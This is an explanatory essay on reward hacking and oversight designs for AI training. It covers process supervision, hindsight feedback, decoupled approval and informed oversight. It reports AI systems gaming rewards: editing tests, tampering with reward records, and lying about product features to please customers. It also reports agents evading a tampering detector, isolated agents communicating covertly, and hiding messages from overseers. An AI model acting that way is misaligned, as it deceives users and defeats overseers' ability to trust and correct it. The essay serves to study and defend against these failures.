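Developers can look for errors in a check before they train on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) advises them to feed the check many unusual inputs and count the wrong ones it accepts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) took an exact check, weakened it in seven realistic ways and trained a policy against each version. By examining the check and running a short pilot, they could predict which kind of failure the full training would produce.

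### Tampering with the check

A programming agent often works on the same computer as the tests that score it. If it can edit those tests or the file that holds the results, the influence path is open, and it can raise its reward without writing a better program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places such tampering at the far end of a scale that begins with padding an answer to make it look thorough, and suggests that models move toward tampering as they become more capable.

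In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, starting with flattery, and then gave them a chance to change their own reward. The models did so in a small share of attempts, although they had never trained on that task. The tasks were artificial, but the study gave early evidence that one kind of gaming could lead to a more serious kind.

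A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), used programming tasks from the company's real training. A model that learned to cheat on them also began to behave badly elsewhere, including deceiving its overseers. The researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat, so the study can't show how often ordinary training would have the same result. But it suggests that training with a faulty check can cause bad behavior well beyond the tasks being checked.

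In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another during a test, had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. Developers therefore can't assume that the limits they set will hold. Hiding the answers isn't enough protection either, since an agent that understands the scoring can still look for any difference between a high score and a good result. Developers can close much of the influence path by keeping the tests and the record where the agent can't change them, but this doesn't fix a test that accepts bad work.

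### Judging advice after its consequences

An accurate check can also miss harms that are rare or come later. A program that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. The effects of bad career advice may take years to appear, and no program can test for them on the day the model gives the advice.

In hindsight feedback, the overseer gives a rating only after seeing the results, real or simulated. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated results because letting real people live with the consequences of bad advice would be impractical and often unethical.

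The main setting is an online shop. A customer wants a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot about the three products on offer. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' true features. Another language model plays the customer and decides what to buy, if anything. In ordinary training, the simulated customer compares two chatbot conversations immediately after the decision. In hindsight training, the customer learns whether the purchase met the requirement before comparing the conversations.

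The researchers also calculated the true utility of each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest score was 1.

When trained on immediate ratings, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true utility of its customers' decisions fell to −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When trained on hindsight ratings, it reached a satisfaction of only 0.41, but true utility rose to +0.18. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

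They then tested shopping chatbots on 200 people. Half talked to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained on hindsight ratings.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

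People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the result, so a trial that ended there would have missed the difference. But the task was simple, because each customer had one definite requirement and the simulation could look up whether the product met it.

### What the simulation must get right

The simulated result must not depend on what the chatbot said. If the chatbot falsely promises 8K resolution and the simulator treats the promise as true, the simulated customer will receive an 8K television, and training will reward lying again. Liang and colleagues recommend leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. This works in the shop, where a table lists the facts, but nobody has such a table for most medical or career decisions.

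According to Liang and colleagues, the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, because a chatbot has no incentive to mislead people if its words can't affect the simulated result. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller base model, true utility still reached +0.12. However, a chatbot can exploit a simulator's errors without misleading anyone. If the simulator overrates one brand, training will favour recommending it, even if the chatbot describes it truthfully.

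The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose the reward on each day counts for a fraction γ of the reward on the day before, and the simulation stops after *N* days. Liang and colleagues show that a comparison of two policies can then be wrong by up to

γ^(N+1) × (highest daily reward − lowest daily reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and daily rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total over unlimited time is 100 points. The error can be as large as 36 points if the simulation stops after 100 days, but is below 1 after 500. It shrinks this fast only because the formula gives little weight to distant days. If a harm in ten years matters as much as one tomorrow, a short simulation can't guarantee a small error.

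Hindsight corrects an overseer's forecast, but the reward is still an overseer's rating. A chatbot that persuades people to want what it recommends could satisfy them both before and after they buy it. The MONA paper also objects that hindsight lets an action's effects on the overseer count towards its reward.

### How far a few correct answers go

Developers often know the right answers to a small share of their problems and have to rely on a judge for the rest. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much those few answers help. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a language model as the evaluator. For each solution, they asked the evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. The basic form of this method, which they call RLME, uses no correct answers.

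RLME at first raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as that of a model trained on the correct answers. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The model had begun to write formulaic solutions, with assurances that the answer was right in place of reasoning. The same model was also the evaluator, and it tended to agree with these assurances.

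Using four different models as evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy learned a style of wrong solution that most of them accepted. Averaging over several evaluators removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share.

The researchers then gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training. With answers to 1%, it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness.

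The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few answers were enough. If a solution's empty assurances raise the evaluator's probability of "yes" from 90% to 99%, the reward rises by about 0.1. If the evaluator can see that the answer is wrong and puts the probability at 0.1%, the reward is about 7 points lower than it would be for a certain "yes", so one exposed error can cancel out about 70 of the small gains. The policy also can't limit its good behavior to cases where it risks exposure, because the correct answer appears in the evaluator's instructions and not in the policy's.

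The problems that had known answers were the same kind as the rest, which may not be true elsewhere. If developers have trusted answers only to easy questions, a policy might learn to be accurate on those and merely persuasive on the hard ones. Training can produce a split like this, as it did in Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which behaved well with most users and manipulated a few. Moya and colleagues' audits covered a random sample of all accepted answers, and audits elsewhere may not.

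### Where outcome rewards are safest

Outcome rewards are safest when developers can check every answer and when passing the check means the model has done what they wanted. Formal proof comes closest to meeting both conditions. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but the statement may be a few lines long even if the proof fills many pages. Tests for a program are also easy to run, but they rarely cover everything its users will do with it.

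*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, describes a "reliability cliff", where a reward's agreement with the truth falls sharply once it can no longer be checked mechanically. Developers who train a model to produce advice, essays or research plans need a person or a model to judge the results, so the reward becomes approval again.

DeepSeek had to do this as well. The version trained only on checkable problems was hard to read, mixed languages and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the finished R1, the company added a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by another of its language models. The final training stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used such preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

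## Supervising the steps of the work

When no program can check a result, an overseer can still rate the steps of the work. Researchers use "process-based supervision" to mean two things. Most work on language models uses process rewards, which are step ratings meant to help a model reach better final answers. The model gets feedback in more places and learns faster, but training still reinforces anything that improves the final score. In AI safety, the aim is often to stop rewarding results at all. Each step earns only its own rating, so the model never learns to take a step merely because the result scored well. This is a form of myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on its immediate reward.

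### Credit for one step out of three

Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, give the usual formula:

credit for step t = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

Here *r* is the reward for a step, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

Suppose an agent prepares the data from a drug trial, runs the statistics and writes up the finding. An overseer rates each of these three steps, and the client then rates the finished report, both out of 10. While preparing the data, the agent can drop the patients who did worst. The overseer dislikes this, but doing so makes the later steps look tidier and the client happier. The table sets γ to 1.

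| What the agent does in step 1 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result | Standard credit for step 1 | Myopic credit for step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all patients | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Drops the worst cases | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 25 | 3 |

Standard training makes dropping patients more common, even though the overseer gave it half the rating. Myopic training makes it rarer.

Designers have to remove the client's rating and also stop the ratings of later steps from counting toward earlier ones. If they removed only the client's rating, keeping all patients would win by 18 points to 17. But if dropping the worst cases raised the ratings of steps 2 and 3 by one more point each, dropping them would win by 19 to 18. The overseer also has to recognise that dropping patients is a problem. If it passes for routine cleaning and earns a 7, even myopic training will reinforce it.

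### Ought's argument for supervising process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argued for process supervision when there was little experimental evidence for or against it. Ought, a research organisation interested in using AI for scientific literature reviews, pointed out that people often trust work without having seen how similar work turned out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. To build AI systems that deserve this kind of trust, developers would have to break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, and have people demonstrate or judge each one.

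Supervising steps could work where outcome data barely exist, as with the effects of a policy over several decades. A system also gains nothing from gaming an outcome measure if it isn't trained on one. Ought feared that capable systems trained on outcomes would eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions, if that were the easiest way to score well.

Many systems fall between outcome-based and process-based training. A business adviser trained on outcomes would learn from its clients' returns, while one trained on process would imitate decisions that looked good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand. A mixed version might use an opaque predictor of returns to choose between options the supervisor considers equally good.

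Ought also saw why developers might abandon the approach. Training all the parts of a system together on a given metric can almost always improve that metric, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. Research on vision and language had already moved toward joint training, and the later success of training on checkable answers fits the same pattern.

The idea is older than Ought's essay. According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, Holden Karnofsky cited Ought for it but got it mainly from Paul Christiano. The idea is now also called MONA, according to a 2025 update to that post.

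### Two experiments in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

Some of the researchers' models learned only from final answers, by generating many solutions and training on those that ended correctly. Others learned from full solutions written by people. The researchers also trained outcome reward models, which predict whether the final answer will be right, and process reward models, which predict whether the steps so far are right. For the process reward models, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

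| Training | How the system chose its answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step ratings | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
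| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome predictions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Final answers were about equally good with either kind of feedback, but the models that learned only from final answers made more mistakes in their reasoning steps. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still gave the correct total for two days.

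The last row of the table is surprising because the outcome reward model had never seen a step label, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time. They agreed with the final-answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step, such as manipulating a user, can help achieve the desired outcome.

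The step-error figures are also noisy. Each comes from 200 problems, and the 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, or 22.8% if only one did.

Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode when they trained on step ratings. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest rating and continued from there. This is close to myopic training, but information about results still affected the training. The human raters saw a reference solution, the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model, and the researchers picked the best round of training by its final answers.

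Uesato and colleagues also explain how rating each action separately could remove the incentive to change users' preferences. An assistant could still change those preferences, but the change would not raise the reward of the action that caused it. Experiments with school mathematics can't test this, because there is no user to influence.

OpenAI followed with a larger study on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and mostly stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mainly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model had rated highly, because labels on these were the most useful for improving the model.

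The finished process reward model scored a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. When the model chose among many attempts by a model based on GPT-4, its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, a higher rate than either an outcome reward model or a majority vote achieved. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

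The two large reward models had trained on different data, so the researchers also compared smaller ones trained on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled. Training on step labels again produced better results. Lightman and colleagues think this is because nearly every attempt at a hard problem goes wrong somewhere, so labelling the whole solution "wrong" adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the mistake is. They call the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better, but say nobody knows how far this extends beyond mathematics.

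In OpenAI's experiment with process supervision, Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward model and used it to pick among solutions from a fixed model, so the model writing the solutions had no chance to learn what the reward model would overlook. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the method as directly training a model to reason in ways that people endorse, but the experiment did not do this. The researchers also judged success by final answers, so their results are evidence about process rewards but provide little evidence about myopic training.

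### Training a policy on process rewards

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on OpenAI's labels and then trained policies against it. When they used the standard formula for assigning credit, training collapsed after about 25 updates. The policy learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem and skip the solution, because the remarks earned good ratings and attempts to solve the problem risked bad ones.

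Their remedy was to credit each step with the lowest rating from that point on, instead of the sum, so extra steps no longer add credit. If we leave out the client's rating, keeping all the patients in the drug trial now earns 6 and dropping some earns 3. But an early step can still gain credit by raising a low rating that comes later, so this isn't myopic training.

With this change, a model that had averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks reached 49.3% when trained on step ratings alone. It reached 48.3% when trained on checked final answers instead, and needed about three times as many updates to get to the same accuracy. Combining step ratings with checked answers to a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%, which is 5 points higher than checked answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from a single benchmark. The lead was 3.8 and 2.7 points for two other starting models.

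In every run trained on step ratings alone, accuracy eventually fell while the ratings rose. The policies ended up writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scored each step without information about whether another would follow, and it did not rate these outputs as wrong.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got a similar result with two public process reward models. They trained a small policy on very hard competition problems, with the step scores as its only reward. With one reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the other, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy wrote only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

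To find out what the first policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so style accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model to score well through good mathematics, so the experiment shows what a policy learns when it can't do the task well.

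Other ways of combining step ratings have their own loopholes. In one scheme in *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up 60%. The policy learned to write more and more steps. Padding works because one bad step in four lowers the average to 75%, but one in twenty lowers it only to 95%. Another scheme had the opposite effect, and the policy put its entire solution into one step.

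Process rewards can still provide information that a check of the final answer misses. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on final answers alone made models worse at abductive reasoning, or inferring an explanation from observations. Giving 20% of the reward for matching the correct reasoning reversed the decline. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off much as most recent work does. A trustworthy check of the answer is hard to game but doesn't show which steps helped, while a learned process reward model gives feedback on every step but can be biased and exploitable. The best results so far come from combining answer checks with process reward models.

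### Step ratings computed from later success

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes an earlier system, Math-Shepherd, which rates a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking the final answers. If six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, the step might get a score of 0.75.

This reintroduces the outcome signal. Suppose developers rated the drug-trial agent's steps this way, and the client accepted 8 of 10 reports written after the agent dropped patients but only 3 of 10 written after it kept them all. Dropping patients would then get a rating of 0.8, and keeping them all would get 0.3. Training each step only on its own rating wouldn't help, because the rating is now a forecast of the client's approval. The agent would learn to drop patients because the client had accepted more reports when it did,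 which is what myopic training is meant to prevent.

The gap between a step's approval and its effect on the outcome matters less in mathematics, because developers can check the final answer and a bad step seldom leads to a correct answer. It matters more for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a reward model on such estimates. The agent's process reward kept rising after its success rate had begun to fall. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, since all their scores rose.

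The term "process reward model" doesn't distinguish these cases. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applies it to any model trained on labels for individual steps, including labels based on the results of continuations. Human labels can also reflect results, since a person may approve of a step because such steps usually lead to good ones. Lightman's labellers knew the correct final answer to each problem. To tell whether a system uses myopic process supervision, one has to find out what the raters knew and how they decided.

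### A step rating is still approval

An overseer who rates steps can be fooled about each one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training of reward models. The models read two answers to a prompt, critique each and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Even strong models gave flawed critiques for roughly a quarter to a third of their correct choices.

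The researchers therefore added a process reward for critiques that made the same main points as a human critic. This improved accuracy by an average of about two percentage points across seven benchmarks. But with longer training, the models began to repeat identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward, for choosing the better answer, fell. An earlier version had rewarded models for covering as many of the human critic's points as possible, which led them to write far too many critiques.

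Repeating a critique adds nothing to it, so the extra reward came from how the critique looked to the scoring model. The researchers told the model to check for repetition first. That addresses only this trick, just as the white lines did for the robotic hand. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a formal specification. Such a program is harder to fool, but it works only for steps that someone can specify formally.

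### Written reasoning is a report

For a language model, the steps are usually sentences about its reasoning. Uesato and colleagues caution that these sentences don't necessarily represent how the model reached its answer, because most of the work happens inside the network. They consider this especially important when a model might deceive. The mismatch in the face-mask solution is harmless. Its sentence makes no sense, but its arithmetic is right, so the model presumably handled the problem better than it explained it.

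Rating a model's written reasoning trains what the model writes, and may or may not change how it decides. Penalising visible bad reasoning can hide it without removing it. An overseer can judge a step more reliably when the step is an action, such as deleting rows from a table, because the rows are gone whatever reasons the model gives.

Ought's proposal would narrow the gap by dividing the work among small components with limited hidden computation. Each component would receive only a written question and return only a written answer, so an overseer could inspect everything that passes between components, but not the computation inside them.

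## Rating proposed actions separately from their effects

Even when each step is trained only on its own rating, a step can raise that rating by changing the overseer or the record before the overseer responds. An agent that deletes rows from a table could also edit its score in the same step, and myopic training would reinforce the edit because the higher rating comes immediately. Designers can try to prevent this by having the overseer rate the action as a proposal, so that carrying it out doesn't affect the rating.

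### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano proposed a design of this kind in a 2014 essay, which also appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to reduce waiting times. A system whose goal is short waiting times might turn patients away if that is the quickest method. One that seeks high ratings from the hospital's manager might falsify the figures, because good figures would please the manager. An approval-directed system would estimate how the manager would rate a proposal to falsify the figures. A manager who understood the proposal would rate it very low, and their later pleasure at the false figures wouldn't affect that rating.

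Because the rating is hypothetical, the manager usually doesn't have to give one, so one person can oversee many systems. The estimate can also assume more careful thought than any real manager could give, such as several hours on each decision with a team of assistants. Christiano preferred a few hours to unlimited reflection, because people who thought for a very long time might end up with different values.

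The drawback is that the agent's performance is limited by whichever is less capable, the agent or its overseer. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano suggested that the overseer could instead rate small internal decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. A system that makes billions of such decisions, each after long hypothetical thought, could play much better than its overseer.

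The overseer also has to account for the agent's uncertainty when choosing ratings. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.995, so the agent takes the detour.

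Christiano expected such agents' failures to be mild. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, the agent would act carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem.

To build an approval-directed agent today, designers would probably have to train it on examples of real ratings. The hypothetical rating then becomes a forecast of the rating the overseer will later enter, if they enter one. The agent picks the action with the highest forecast and doesn't try to change what the overseer will say. But the forecast depends partly on what the agent expects itself to do, since its behaviour affects the overseer. Christiano thought this version was promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

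### Corrupt feedback

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into training algorithms in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They assumed that an agent might be able to interfere with any feedback it receives.

In their model, the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and reaches a new state *s′*. It also submits a query *k*, which names an action for the overseer to judge. The overseer's true rating of that action in state *s* is δ(s, k), but the agent receives

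observed rating = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

where *c* is the corruption function. It depends on the new state because the action may have altered the overseer or the record. If *c* could be anything, no algorithm could learn from the ratings. For example, a corruption that always replaced them with the same number would leave no information about what the overseer thinks. The paper therefore concentrates on additive, query-independent corruption:

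observed rating = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

An agent that presses a button to add points to its score fits this description, as long as the button adds the same number whichever action the overseer is rating.

The true rating has to reflect an action's long-term consequences, because training is myopic. The theory assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough to judge these consequences in advance.

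### How decoupled approval works

In ordinary approval training, the overseer rates the action that the agent took, so *k* and *a* are the same. If the action tampers with the feedback, it also raises its own rating. The overseer could avoid this by reading a description of each action and rating it before the agent acts, but the agent would have to wait for every rating. Decoupled approval gets a similar result without the wait. Its policy gradient version repeats four steps:

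1. Draw an action *a* from the policy and carry it out.
2. Draw a query *k* from the same policy, independently of *a*.
3. Collect the overseer's rating of *k*, including any corruption that *a* caused.
4. Make *k* more or less likely, in proportion to the rating.

The last step changes the policy's parameters θ by

learning rate × observed rating × ∇ log π(k | s)

where π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses *k* in state *s*, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make *k* more likely.

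Suppose an honest action merits a rating of 1 and a tampering action merits 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever rating comes next. In ordinary training, honesty receives 1 and tampering receives 0 + 5 = 5, so training makes tampering more common. Decoupled training has four possible cases.

| Action taken | Action rated | True rating | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | 1 |
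| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 5 |

If the policy tampers half the time, all four cases are equally likely, and queries about honesty earn 3.5 on average while queries about tampering earn 2.5. In general, if the policy tampers with probability *p*, the averages are 1 + 5*p* and 5*p*, so honesty always earns 1 more on average. A single update can still move the policy in the wrong direction, as when the agent tampers and receives 5 for a query about tampering. The corruption makes training noisier but doesn't change the average direction of the updates.

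The general proof works the same way. Because the agent draws *a* and *k* independently, the expected update separates into two parts:

E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The left-hand part is the update that honest feedback would give. The right-hand part is zero because a policy's probabilities always add up to one. A bonus that is the same for every query pushes up the probability of every action at once, and these effects cancel out. The overseer only needs to prefer better actions and doesn't have to recognise tampering.

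### A hidden link between actions and queries

Drawing the two actions separately doesn't always prevent tampering. Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. This version can learn to tamper unless a correction is added.

Combining ratings from different periods of training causes the problem. Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time in one period and 10% in another of equal length. The average bonus is 4.5 in the first period and 0.5 in the second. Most queries about tampering come from the first period, because the same policy chooses both actions and queries. Over both periods, ratings average 4.1 for queries about tampering and 1.9 for queries about honesty, although honesty is rated 1 point higher within each period.

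The correction weights each query in inverse proportion to its probability, so rare queries count for more. Both periods then contribute equally to each estimate, and the averages become 3.5 for honesty and 2.5 for tampering. In a similar test with a bonus of 10, the corrected algorithm favoured the honest action most of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected algorithm did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval training in none.

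### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks records each rating. The agent can corrupt a rating by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode.

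A neural network trained on true rewards served as the overseer. It rated each action by how much reward the action was likely to lead to, compared with the average action. The researchers classed an episode as tampering if the observed and true ratings ever differed by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
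| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, corrected Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Incorruptible true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from switching to myopic training on approval, before decoupling was added. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could benefit from seeking out the blocks, whereas one trained myopically on approval tampered only when it came across a block on its way to the apples. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably knocked into blocks by accident. The figures average only two training runs per method, but for most methods the runs differed by less than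 three percentage points.

The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A detector penalises only the tampering it can recognise, whereas decoupling removes the reward even for kinds of tampering nobody has thought of. Decoupling doesn't penalise tampering, though, so Uesato and colleagues suggest using both.

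The simulated overseer's task was easier than a person's would be. It had information about which actions led to apples, and it could rate actions throughout roughly 100 million steps. A human overseer would have to imagine the results of actions that the agent never took. People would also find it easier to rate instructions such as "go through the door" than individual motor commands. But a single instruction can cover a long sequence of movements, including tampering, so myopic training alone would offer less protection and decoupling would matter more.

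### When corruption favours some queries

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real situations. The table shows the results of changing the worked case. As before, *p* is the probability that the agent takes the bad action, and the two middle columns give average observed ratings.

| Effect of the bad action | Query about honesty | Query about the bad action | When honesty leads |
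|---|---|---|---|
| Taking it adds 5 to every rating | 1 + 5p | 5p | Always |
| Taking it replaces every rating with 5 | 1 + 4p | 5p | Unless p is 100% |
| Taking it adds 5 only to its own rating | 1 | 5p | If p is below 20% |
| Its description adds 5 to its own rating | 1 | 5 | Never |

Replacing the ratings isn't additive corruption, but honesty still leads, by a margin that shrinks as tampering becomes more common.

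The third row describes what the paper calls a self-aggrandizing action. For example, an agent might send the overseer an article arguing for the action it has just taken. This raises the action's rating only if the agent takes the action and the overseer is asked about it at the same time, which seldom happens while the policy rarely chooses it. A policy that starts with less than a 20% chance of taking the action should therefore move towards honesty on average, and one that starts above 20% should move towards tampering. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this is why decoupling worked in REALab, where their assumption doesn't strictly hold.

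In the last row, the proposal itself persuades the overseer. It gets the same inflated rating whichever action the agent takes, so decoupling makes no difference. Decoupled approval can block the part of the influence path that runs through executed actions, but it leaves the appearance path open. For example, a misleading description of the robotic hand's planned movement could still earn approval.

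This is a serious limitation for chatbots, because an overseer has to read an answer to rate it. If raters prefer flattery, they will prefer it even in answers shown to them only for rating. Reading proposals could also change an overseer's views permanently. The formal model leaves this out because it assumes that only the action taken can change the state.

### Searching for actions that fool the evaluator

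Some critics think approval-directed agents are a mistake in principle. An agent that looks for the action with the highest predicted approval is also looking for the overseer's worst errors, since an overrated action can score higher than a good one. Making the overseer hypothetical stops the agent from tampering with them, but doesn't stop it from finding a proposal they would misjudge.

How much this matters depends on how many proposals the agent can consider. Suppose one proposal in a million would fool the overseer into giving it top marks. An agent that compares ten random proposals has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one, but an agent that compares ten million will almost certainly find several. The risk is therefore fairly low for a robot choosing between a few movements, but much higher for a system that can propose any three paragraphs of English. Giving the overseer more time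 makes such errors rarer, but a more capable agent can search through more proposals to find them.

Christiano replied that the agent's internal decisions should be approval-directed too. The agent would follow a line of thought only if the overseer would approve of it, and a sensible overseer wouldn't approve of the agent looking for mistakes in the overseer's ratings. But an overseer can also misjudge a line of thought, so this may only move the errors from ratings of actions to ratings of thoughts.

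Critics of approval would prefer an agent that values good results directly. They compare a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about their mother thinking they work hard. Only the second has a reason to deceive her. Defenders of approval answer that the mother still has to instil the value, and she can misjudge how to do that too. A child praised for effort might come to value difficulty instead, and choose harder and harder courses while their grades fall. Defenders add that an evaluator needn't be perfect, as long as the agent can't find its remaining errors. The two sides disagree about whether an imperfect evaluator or an imperfectly instilled value would do more damage.

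Rating proposals during training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that seeks high ratings, but training is itself a search for proposals that rate highly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper supplies its training signal, and less likely when the system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output. If some way of thinking happens to earn a high rating by triggering a flaw in the evaluator, training will reinforce it without the agent having planned to exploit the flaw, so an overseer who inspects the agent's reasoning for hostile intentions will find none.

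### When the agent knows more than the overseer

An overseer can also misjudge a proposal because the agent knows something about it that the overseer doesn't. Researchers call this the informed oversight problem, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes it as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. It can arise even when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent.

Suppose an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle but hands over only some of the numbers. The overseer wants numbers that belong to a complete solution. They may be able to find solutions themselves, but if the puzzle has many, most won't match the agent's numbers. The overseer can't tell whether the agent's numbers belong to a solution, so their rating can't reward the agent for getting them right.

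This case has an easy fix, since the agent can show the rest of its solution. A harder case is an agent that must produce pictures of cats without hidden messages. The overseer can't see whether a picture contains a message, so every picture gets the same rating. The agent could prove that it hid a message by revealing the code, but it has no simple way to prove that it didn't hide one.

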